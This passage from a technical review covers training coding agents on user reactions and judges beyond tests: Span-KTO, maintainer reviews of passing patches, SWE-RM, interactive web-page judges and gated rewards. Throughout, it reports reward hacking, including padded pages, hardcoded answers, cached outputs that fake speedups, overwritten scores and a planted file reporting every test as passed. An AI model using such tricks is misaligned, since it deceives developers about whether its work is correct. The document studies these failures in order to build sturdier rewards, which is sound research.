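Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and won't put up with cheating, so each attempted hack reveals a problem to fix.

This is partly right. Much of the cheating on test suites, such as looking up a published fix, depends on the artificial setting. Users also notice quickly when an agent breaks its tool calls or keeps asking questions.

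But users can expose only the problems they notice. If an agent writes `return 2` for a list that happens to be [1,2,3], the user may be satisfied for a while. Jackson and colleagues also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is true by definition, but the reward may not capture what users want, and both of Composer's hacks worked because it failed to do so.

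Cursor says it found the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, which can also work without users. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5 became more prone to reward hacking after training on more synthetic tasks, and that Cursor found the problems with monitoring agents. So hacks are easier to catch in simulated training than the argument suggests. Live use adds another chance to catch them, mainly those that get in the user's way.

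### How the Qwen Team labelled its engineers' reactions

The Qwen Team used recorded sessions instead of a live cycle. The sessions came from senior software engineers at its own company, who used a coding assistant for daily work such as fixing bugs and designing systems. *The Verification Horizon* describes 125,528 sessions, half of which ended within three rounds. A round is one user message and the assistant's full response.

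A model judge read each user message and labelled the user's attitude to the previous response as positive, negative or neutral. It had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users mostly move on to their next request, so the neutral group must contain many successes, along with failures nobody had noticed.

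The negative messages were much clearer. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of them, compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones. It also recorded the reason for each complaint:

| Reason for the complaint | Share of negative messages |
|---|---|
| The assistant understood the task but made a mistake | 56.6% |
| It misunderstood the request | 21.1% |
| It left something out | 8.9% |
| It did more than the user asked | 6.3% |
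| It worked inefficiently | 4.9% |
| It communicated badly | 2.1% |

Some of these complaints concern things tests rarely cover. One user told the assistant to restore the colours it had changed without being asked, and another objected that it had started coding while they were still discussing the approach.

The judge also recorded whether each reaction was fair. Its instructions give the example of a user who approves a recursive function (one that calls itself) after looking only at its first line. The function has no stopping condition, so it would never finish properly. The judge must label the reaction positive, because the user was satisfied, but also unreasonable, so that training doesn't treat the code as a good example.

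The judge rated 98.9% of reactions reasonable. This is weak evidence that users were right about the code, because the judge didn't run the programs and read only a shortened record that left out most of the output from the assistant's tools. It could catch a missing stopping condition by reading the function, but it would probably miss many of the subtler bugs that the engineers missed.

### Why discarding bad responses hurt

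The obvious way to use these labels is to imitate the responses users liked and ignore the ones they disliked. The Qwen Team tried this by varying the weight on disliked responses, where 1 meant imitating them as much as neutral ones and 0 meant discarding them.

| Weight on disliked responses | Average score on three versions of SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
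| 0 | 37.2% |

Discarding the disliked responses lowered the score by 4.6 points compared with ordinary imitation. The team attributes this to the useful material those responses still contain. An assistant may find the right file, read it, run the right commands and then make one mistake in the edit. The user's "still doesn't work" marks the whole response as disliked, so the good steps are discarded with the mistake.

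This can't be the whole explanation, because a weight of 0.5 keeps some of that material and did even worse than a weight of 0. The results may partly reflect unstable training. Either way, changing the weight only changes how strongly the model imitates a response, so it can't teach the model to avoid one.

### The span-level preference loss

To teach the model what to avoid, the team adapted KTO, which learns from single labelled answers instead of pairs. The team's version, Span-KTO, applies the labels to parts of a session. A span S is a stretch of the assistant's output that drew a positive or negative reaction, normally its whole response to one request.

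The method first measures how much more probable training has made the span:

r(S) = Σ [log π(t) − log π₀(t)],

where the sum runs over the tokens t in the span, and π and π₀ are the probabilities under the model in training and the frozen copy, as in DPO. The method then subtracts z, a running average of r over recent spans, to get a(S) = r(S) − z. The loss, which training tries to make as low as possible, is

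- −λ₊ σ(β a(S)) if the user reacted positively,
- −λ₋ σ(−β a(S)) if the user reacted negatively.

Here λ₊ and λ₋ weight the liked and disliked spans, β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes, and σ, as before, gives a number between 0 and 1. The loss therefore falls when liked spans become more probable than average and disliked ones less probable. The model trains on neutral responses by ordinary imitation.

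For a disliked span of 1,000 tokens, with β at 0.01, both λs at 1 and z at 0, r is 0 and the loss is −0.5 before training. If each token becomes about 10% less probable, r falls to roughly −100 and the loss to −0.73. If each becomes about 40% less probable, r is about −500 and the loss is −0.99. Since the loss can't go below −1, making the span even less probable would barely reduce the loss. This limits how much training suppresses the useful steps in a disliked response.

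The example also shows that β must be so small because the changes add up over every token, and an agent's response can be very long. The team got its best results with β at 0.01, and halving or doubling it lowered the scores.

### What the Qwen Team gained

On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for imitating all the responses equally and about 55.2% for the best reweighting. It beat imitation by 7.8 points on the multilingual version of SWE-bench, and it raised the score on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which measures how well agents follow instructions, it was only 0.4 points ahead of reweighting.

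The model trained by imitation had learned from the same sessions, so familiarity with the company's work doesn't fully explain the large gain on the internal benchmark. The scores are probably somewhat inflated because the comparison uses the best saved version of each model. The team also chose β by its results on three of the benchmarks, but Span-KTO still scored 57.6% and 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified with the other two values, so the choice of β doesn't explain the whole gain there.

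A model judge also scored the agents' behaviour on the tasks they failed. After training with Span-KTO, efficiency scores were 34.5% higher and communication scores were 26.5% higher. An agent that stops repeating a failed approach and reports the problem clearly is more useful than one that doesn't, even if both fail the same tests.

These experiments compare ways of learning from the same reactions. They don't show whether a model learns more from reactions than from tests, or how much reactions would improve a model already trained on tests.

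The Qwen Team chose not to train a reward model on the reactions, because the code model could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Labelling old sessions avoids this at first, since the responses already exist and can't adapt to the judge. But the team also wants each improved model to produce the next set of sessions. If it does, each round will again reward whatever the judge and the users overlook.

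### Whose reactions count, and how soon

The Qwen Team learned from senior engineers at one company. Their complaints are probably better informed than most, but a model trained on them may also pick up that company's habits. Cursor learns from a wider range of users, but not from those who have Privacy Mode on, which prevents training on their data. In the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, a user quotes the company as saying that more than half of its users have it on. According to *Cursor*, guidance from the British government department Defra, business accounts have it on by default, while people on the free and Pro plans must turn it on themselves. Cursor's training data may therefore represent individuals better than professional teams.

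Users react to an agent's work in different ways, which could affect what a model learns from them. Cursor found that more experienced developers are more likely to plan before asking for code. They may reject a poor plan before the agent has written anything, while a beginner might accept the code and discover the problem later. People who use the agent most, or complain most readily, also supply more of the data.

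Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would help when teams disagree about taste, such as how many comments to write. These versions would do less for people who never react to the agent, such as a colleague who later maintains the code or a customer whose data the code exposes.

Those people's problems also appear too late. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of an edit. A security flaw may take a month to surface, and with an update every five hours, the model that wrote it could be 144 versions old by then. Waiting for such problems would make the training data badly out of date. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer before users return, which should make reactions rarer but clearer, since users will judge finished work.

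### Consent and customers' code

A company that learns from developers' reactions must usually also store the code they reacted to. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customers' data when Privacy Mode is on, but when it is off, the company may store their code, prompts and editor actions and use them to train its models. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same clause in September 2026.

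Cursor's separate privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, rules out training on users' inputs and the model's suggestions, except for material that is flagged for security review, that users report themselves, or that they have "explicitly agreed" to share for training. The two documents seem consistent only if turning Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement.

The person who agrees to share code may not own it. A freelancer who turns Privacy Mode off could be sharing a client's program. For people who use Cursor through an employer, ConductAtlas notes that the employer's contract governs the data, so the programmers whose reactions train the model may have had no say.

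The company that holds the data can also change. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build. Cursor had promised in its Slack app directory listing that data from users without Privacy Mode would never go to "third-party training". It is unclear whether SpaceX counts as a third party now that it owns Cursor. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that, around the time of the purchase, Cursor employees looked into whether SpaceX had received such data, but the investigation alone doesn't show that it had.

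Anthropic used to train on Claude.ai conversations only if users opted in. Since September 2025 it may do so unless they opt out, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). The code editor Zed promises that prompts and code sent to its hosted models are discarded after the response. A company that keeps none of this material can still count how often users accept suggestions, but it can't train a model on which code they accepted.

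## Judging what tests miss and combining it with execution

Many developers keep an agent's code without reading it closely, but the maintainers of an open-source project usually read a patch before they merge it (add it to the project), because they may have to look after the code for years. Their verdicts show what a patch can lack even when it passes the tests.

### How many passing patches maintainers would merge

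METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and the maintainers accept 25%, the adjusted score is 25/68, or about 37%, which is 23 points below the test score. The actual gap averaged 24 points, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after this adjustment.

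Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so they were false positives like those in the audits of SWE-bench. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which tests rarely check. The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the extra patches only for their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

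These agents had one try and could not respond to a review, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches. Better instructions about each project's conventions might also have saved many of the agents' patches. But METR helped the agents by deleting leftover debugging files by hand and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the share for current agents may well be higher.

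An earlier and smaller study did count missing tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects with strict standards, and 38% of its attempts passed the original programmers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer.

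Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, in which maintainers set the criteria a patch must meet for them to merge it. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest subset, at 13.4%, though models presumably do better on ordinary patches.

Maintainers make mistakes too. A careful reader can see that code is clumsy, but has to run it to find out whether it is faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 agent patches that projects had merged to make a program faster. Only 18 did so, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch had helped. When reviewers rejected patches of this kind, they asked for a measurement only 3% of the time.

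### Security flaws in code that works

Tests and readers can both miss security flaws. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, has models write the server side of web applications, then runs both ordinary tests and attacks on the finished programs. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. SusVibes, from the same year, uses 200 feature requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 61% of them but secure code for only 10.5%, so more than four in five of its working solutions had a flaw.

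SusVibes selects requests that had led people to write insecure code, and both results come from older models. Newer agents can do much better, but not reliably, because they still tend to copy nearby insecure code, as Sun and colleagues found.

Asking programmers to compare two working programs would catch few of these flaws, since the developers in CodePrefBench saw no difference between the secure and insecure programs in most pairs. BaxBench's method is more promising for training because an attack, once written, can be run as another test, which a program fails if the attack succeeds.

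### Scoring patches without running them

Maintainers can't review the hundreds of thousands of attempts in a training run, so developers look for automatic substitutes. One is a reward model that reads an attempt and scores it without running anything. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built one with 30 billion parameters. It reads the full record of an agent's attempt, including every command and the final patch, and answers YES or NO to whether the attempt resolved the issue. Its score is

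s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

where P is the probability it gives each answer. If it gives YES 60% and NO 20%, s is 0.75. The records are long: a model limited to 32,000 tokens could have scored only 12.5% of them, while one with room for 128,000 could score 99.5%.

SWE-RM is good at choosing among attempts. When it picked one of a model's 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate rose from 67.0% to 74.6%, and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash's rose from 51.6% to 62.0%.

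A reward model that is good at choosing among attempts won't necessarily work well for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that improved the choice by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning went smoothly with the first but collapsed with the second. To choose an attempt, a reward model only has to rank a good one first, but training uses the score of every attempt, including the bad ones.

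The version that trained well was clearly better on two other measures. The first, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The second, calibration, is how closely scores match actual success rates, so about 90% of attempts that score 0.9 should succeed. Even the finished SWE-RM has an AUC of only 0.77–0.78 on the Qwen3-Coder models, so it scores a failure above a success in more than a fifth of such pairs.

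After reinforcement learning, a model scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on test results alone and 54.8% when trained on tests combined with SWE-RM. Training with SWE-RM alone gave faster progress at first but weaker progress later. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, the model trained with a badly calibrated reward model scored only 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for the one trained with tests and SWE-RM.

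But SWE-RM doesn't close the gap that METR measured. Its training labels came from tests, so it learned to predict whether a patch would pass them. It can give attempts finer scores than pass or fail, even on tasks that have no tests, but it wasn't trained to give lower scores to passing patches that would be hard to maintain.

### Looking at a web page and clicking on it

Web pages need a different kind of judge, because a page can run without errors and still look terrible or have a button that does nothing. *The Verification Horizon* describes two that the Qwen Team built.

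The first is a static judge, which checks the page's code and screenshots against a checklist. The checklists average about 26 items per task. The largest group of items covers whether the page's functions work, and the rest cover things like content, layout and appearance. The team reports that checklists also helped human raters agree, because they made people less likely to choose an impressive page that didn't work.

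On 671 tasks, the two static judges tested ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons between two pages, and the judge with the higher rank correlation had the lower agreement. A judge can rank models well and still be unreliable about any one page, because errors on single pages can cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks. Single pages matter more for training, because the model learns from the score of each attempt.

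A static judge also misses what happens after a click. Suppose a page lets users enter bids and shows the second highest. The code and screenshot may both look fine, but only someone who enters bids such as 5, 5 and 3 will see how the page handles a tie.

The second judge operates the page:

1. It collects information about the page, such as its buttons and the keys it responds to, and writes a checklist from the user's request.
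2. A model plans all the actions in advance, for example "type 5, press Enter, click Show result".
3. Software carries out the plan in a real browser and records what happens.
4. A judge model compares images from the recording, together with the page's code, with the checklist.

Planning everything in advance takes less computation than letting an agent decide after each click, and it prevents one bad decision from leading to another. But the plan can't adapt when the page does something unexpected, and the judge tests a tie only if the plan includes one.

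When the Qwen Team used static judges as the reward, the model learned to pad its pages with more and more code, which raised its score without improving the pages. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the model scored higher on test tasks. The team attributes this to the reward depending on what the page does when it runs. That is probably the main reason, but the interactive judge also reads the code, so padding could still influence its score, and the model might learn to exploit this in a longer training run.

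The team also had the interactive judge pick the best of four pages per task and fine-tuned a model on its choices. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Without a comparison with pages chosen by a static judge, it's unclear how much of that gain came from letting the judge click through the pages.

### Agents that inspect a whole codebase

A request to build a complete project leaves most design decisions open, so tests written in advance can't cover every way a particular design might fail. For such requests, the Qwen Team uses an agent judge that turns the description into a checklist, inspects the project, runs its own tests, and gives an overall score.

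To measure the judge's accuracy, the team took 104 projects that already had test suites and collected up to four attempts at each from various models. The judge scored the attempts without seeing the suites. The team then checked how often its favourite was also the attempt with the best test results, and how much was lost when it wasn't. It rewrote the judge's instructions several times to correct faults it had noticed:

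| Version | Main change to the instructions | Chose the best attempt | Average loss in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% | 8.6 points |
| 2 | Also try the whole program from start to finish | 63.9% | 8.8 points |
| 3 | Don't repair the project, reuse its tests or excuse its failures | 62.4% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% | 8.9 points |
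| 5 | Long lists of banned commands and extra procedures | 59.6% | 9.8 points |

The faults behind version 3 were that the judge sometimes fixed a bug in the project before scoring it, and sometimes dismissed a failed test by arguing that the project's behaviour was acceptable.

The Qwen Team concludes from version 5 that too many rules overwhelm a judge. That is plausible, but the fall from 67.4% to 59.6% amounts to about eight projects, and another judge's accuracy varied by about 10 points when the team reran it. The rise from version 1 to version 4 is also open to doubt. The judge picked the best attempt more often, but its average loss didn't shrink, so its remaining mistakes must have been worse on average. The rise is still more credible than the fall, because other measures of how well the judge's scores followed the test results improved.

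The choice of model mattered at least as much as the wording. With the version 4 instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best attempt 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. Even so, the projects that Opus marked as passing averaged only 61.5% on the original tests.

A judge this imperfect can still help select training data. A model fine-tuned on about 9,000 attempts that a judge had passed scored 23.5% on new projects, compared with 21.6% when the same number were chosen at random. Fine-tuning on all 19,000 attempts raised the score to 24.8%, so selection helps most when data or computing power is limited.

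All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the test results, although the team built the judge because tests miss things. If the judge gives a project a lower score for a real fault that the tests miss, its measured accuracy falls. The figures therefore show how well the judge can replace tests. Human reviewers would be needed to find out whether it detects faults that tests miss.

### A weighted sum or a gate

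Once a developer has a quality score as well as test results, the two have to become a single reward. The obvious way is a weighted sum:

R = w × t + (1 − w) × q,

where t is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, q is a judge's quality score from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on the tests. The alternative is a gate, which multiplies the whole sum by t, so that quality counts only after the tests pass.

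Suppose the user wants the second largest distinct value, the tests include [5,5,3], and w is 0.4:

| Program | Tests (t) | Quality (q) | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correct but plain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Wrong but polished | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the polished wrong program scores higher than the plain correct one. Raising w to 0.5 or more prevents this, because quality can then never make up for a failed suite. But the problem returns if t is the share of tests passed. With w at 0.5, a polished program that passes half the tests scores 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, while a plain program that passes them all scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60.

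Masud and colleagues found that research on code models often combines scores in a fixed weighted sum, and they advise against any sum that lets other scores make up for failed tests. Their example of a gate is Posterior-GRPO, a 2025 training method in which a second model scores the code model's reasoning. The method adds that score only if the finished program passes, so the code model can't earn it by writing impressive explanations of code that fails.

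A gate can't correct weak tests. If the suite contained only [1,2,3], the polished wrong program would pass and score 0.94, while the plain correct one would score 0.52. Of the programs that passed, training would then favour a wrong one most, because the judge gives polished code higher scores.

Tests that reject good code cause the opposite problem. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, but the tests reject two of them for lacking a helper function called `distinct`. Under a gate, those two programs get 0, the same as the four wrong ones. If the two that pass score equally, GRPO gives each rejected program an advantage of −0.58, which makes correct code less likely, however highly a judge rated it. If the tests reject all eight, the model learns nothing from the task.

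Such tests are common, as the audits of SWE-bench found. A weighted sum would give the rejected programs some credit for quality, but it would give a polished wrong program the same credit. As a compromise, the reward that Shum and colleagues used with SWE-RM adds the score s to 1 if the patch passes, to 0 if it fails, and to −0.5 if the agent never finishes. Since s is at most 1, a failing patch can't outrank a passing one, but a failing patch that looks right still gets a higher reward than one that looks clearly wrong.

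That helps when the tests wrongly reject every attempt. But as with partial credit, when every attempt fails, GRPO can strongly reinforce the one with the highest score, even if it only looks right. A strict gate avoids this danger, so it suits tasks with trustworthy tests and a judge that is easy to fool. The compromise makes more sense when the judge is well calibrated and the tests are doubtful.

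### Rewarding speed among correct programs

Speed is the clearest case for a gate, because a wrong program can easily be fast. For example, a "second largest" function that only runs `return 2` is very fast but wrong for most inputs.

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained a model to write faster programs by giving it a reward that rises in steps. Each task comes with a slow but correct baseline program and a fast one by an expert. If these take T_b and T_e seconds and the model's program takes T, the share of the gap that the model closes is

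g = (T_b − T) / (T_b − T_e),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A correct program earns g, plus 0.16 if it beats the baseline and another 0.10 if it matches or beats the expert. It never earns less than 0.15. Wrong programs earn at most 0.10, depending on how far they get. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, the rewards are:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable code | −0.05 |
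| Code that doesn't compile | 0 |
| Code that compiles but doesn't run successfully | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer, at any speed | 0.10 |
| Correct in 12 seconds | 0.15 |
| Correct in 6 seconds | 0.66 |
| Correct in 2 seconds | 1.26 |

Measuring speed against each task's baseline and expert makes rewards comparable across tasks, since saving a second matters far more in a program that takes two seconds than in one that takes an hour. The lower steps give the model something to learn from when every attempt at a task fails.

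Training raised the share of test tasks that Qwen3-32B solved correctly from 11.1% to 54.6%, and the average g over all tasks, counting failures as 0, from 8.1% to 38.6%. Dividing average g by the share of tasks solved shows that the correct programs closed on average about 73% of the gap before training and 71% after it, so most of the gain came from writing more programs that work. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, because the trained model solved many more tasks and the additional ones were probably harder. Jing and colleagues also report that the full reward was more reliable than rewarding only correctness or only speed.

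A strict correctness check does not prevent cheating on speed. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe a benchmark that credits an optimisation only if the output is unchanged and the program beats a set speed. While testing this check, they found that a program could store its answers and return them when an input was repeated. Because the answers were correct, the program passed, and an encryption function appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the legitimate reference solution. They now change the inputs for every timed call.

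### When to imitate and when to use preferences

The rewards above all score a model's new attempts. Developers who have only a fixed collection of better and worse programs can train the model to imitate the better ones, use DPO on the pairs, or do one after the other. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing among these options based on the goal. Imitation should be enough when it's possible to check that an answer is the best one, as with correctness, but DPO should follow imitation when a better answer may always exist, as with speed.

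They reason that imitation raises the probability of the preferred program, while DPO only has to make the rejected program much less likely than the preferred one, and the probability it removes can go to a third, unlabelled program. Suppose a model writes three programs with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the single training pair prefers the first to the second. Probabilities of 20%, 0% and 80% satisfy DPO perfectly, even though the preferred program has become less likely. The model has got worse if the third program is wrong, but if that program is faster than anything in the training data, the model has gained something that imitation couldn't teach it.

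To test this, the researchers trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on pairs for six goals. The table counts the models that scored higher with DPO after imitation than with imitation alone. For every goal except security, the score is the share of problems on which at least one of five answers passed all the tests and met the goal.

| Goal | Best answer checkable? | Models that DPO improved |
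|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Security | Yes | 3 of 6 |
| No signs of poor structure | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Speed | No | 4 of 6 |
| Simplicity | No | 1 of 6 |

The evidence supports the first half of the proposal fairly well. On correctness, the largest Qwen model scored 27.0% after imitation alone and 25.8% after DPO was added. The evidence for the second half is weaker. The four gains in speed were only 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two problems out of 500, and another model lost 2.6 points. On simplicity, imitation alone did better in five of the six models. Yin and colleagues suggest that DPO made the programs simpler but fewer of them correct. The share of correct programs that were simple did rise in three models. For the sixth goal, brevity, they report that adding DPO helped.

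Security also doesn't fit neatly in the first group, because nobody can check that a real program has no security flaws. The researchers could check for the flaws in their insecure programs because they had created those programs by inserting known kinds of flaw.

They also propose mixing DPO with imitation rather than choosing one, and shifting the weight between them during training. If the model gives the tokens of the preferred program a typical probability of 20%, DPO gets 20% of the weight and imitation gets 80%. As the model learns to write such programs, the weight moves to DPO.

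Preference training after imitation can make a model's code somewhat less correct, so developers who use it today also need to check correctness. A gated reward includes that check, provided the code can run.

### Whether judges must be rebuilt as models improve

The Qwen Team argues for constantly rebuilding judges because a fixed judge can fail in two ways. The model may learn to produce answers that the judge rewards but the user doesn't want, or its answers may become so good that the judge can no longer tell them apart.

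The padded web pages and the cheating in the run without a behaviour monitor are both evidence of the first kind of failure. The experience of Zeng and colleagues also suggests it, although the attacks came from deliberate testing of the benchmark. A background process that overwrote the score and a planted file that reported every test as passed also defeated early versions of their checks.

Those cases show that a judge can fail and that a better one helps. The stronger claim is that judges must keep changing along with the model. None of the team's main experiments tests this by training the same model twice, once with a fixed judge and once with an updated one. The team updated the monitor during training but compared it with having no monitor. The interactive judge replaced the static ones and used a different kind of evidence, and it kept working throughout the run shown. The codebase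 judge improved on a fixed set of projects, so its improvement was unrelated to a stronger model.

One result from *SWE-RM* suggests that a judge may not need to be trained on attempts by the model it scores. Shum and colleagues trained one version on attempts by that model and another on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. The two separated successes from failures about equally well, with AUCs of 0.785 and 0.778 for the smaller Qwen3-Coder model and 0.727 and 0.728 for the larger. A version trained on both sources did slightly better. But the scored models weren't being trained against the judge, so the result doesn't show that an old judge would stay reliable if they were.

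Some checks also stay reliable longer than others. A compiler or a proof checker doesn't become easier to fool when a model learns to write more attractive code, although the tests or specifications around it may need work. A judge that relies on appearance is much more vulnerable to this. It makes sense to spend most of the effort on rebuilding these judges and to replace their impressions with measurements wherever possible, as the interactive judge does when it clicks a button.

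Rebuilding a judge can make it worse, as may have happened with version 5 of the Qwen Team's instructions. Developers can't tell this from a rising reward, because the judge assigns the reward. To compare two versions, they need a set of programs that people have reviewed carefully and that nobody used to design either judge. They also need to add new programs as models improve, or the set will contain only mistakes that models no longer make.
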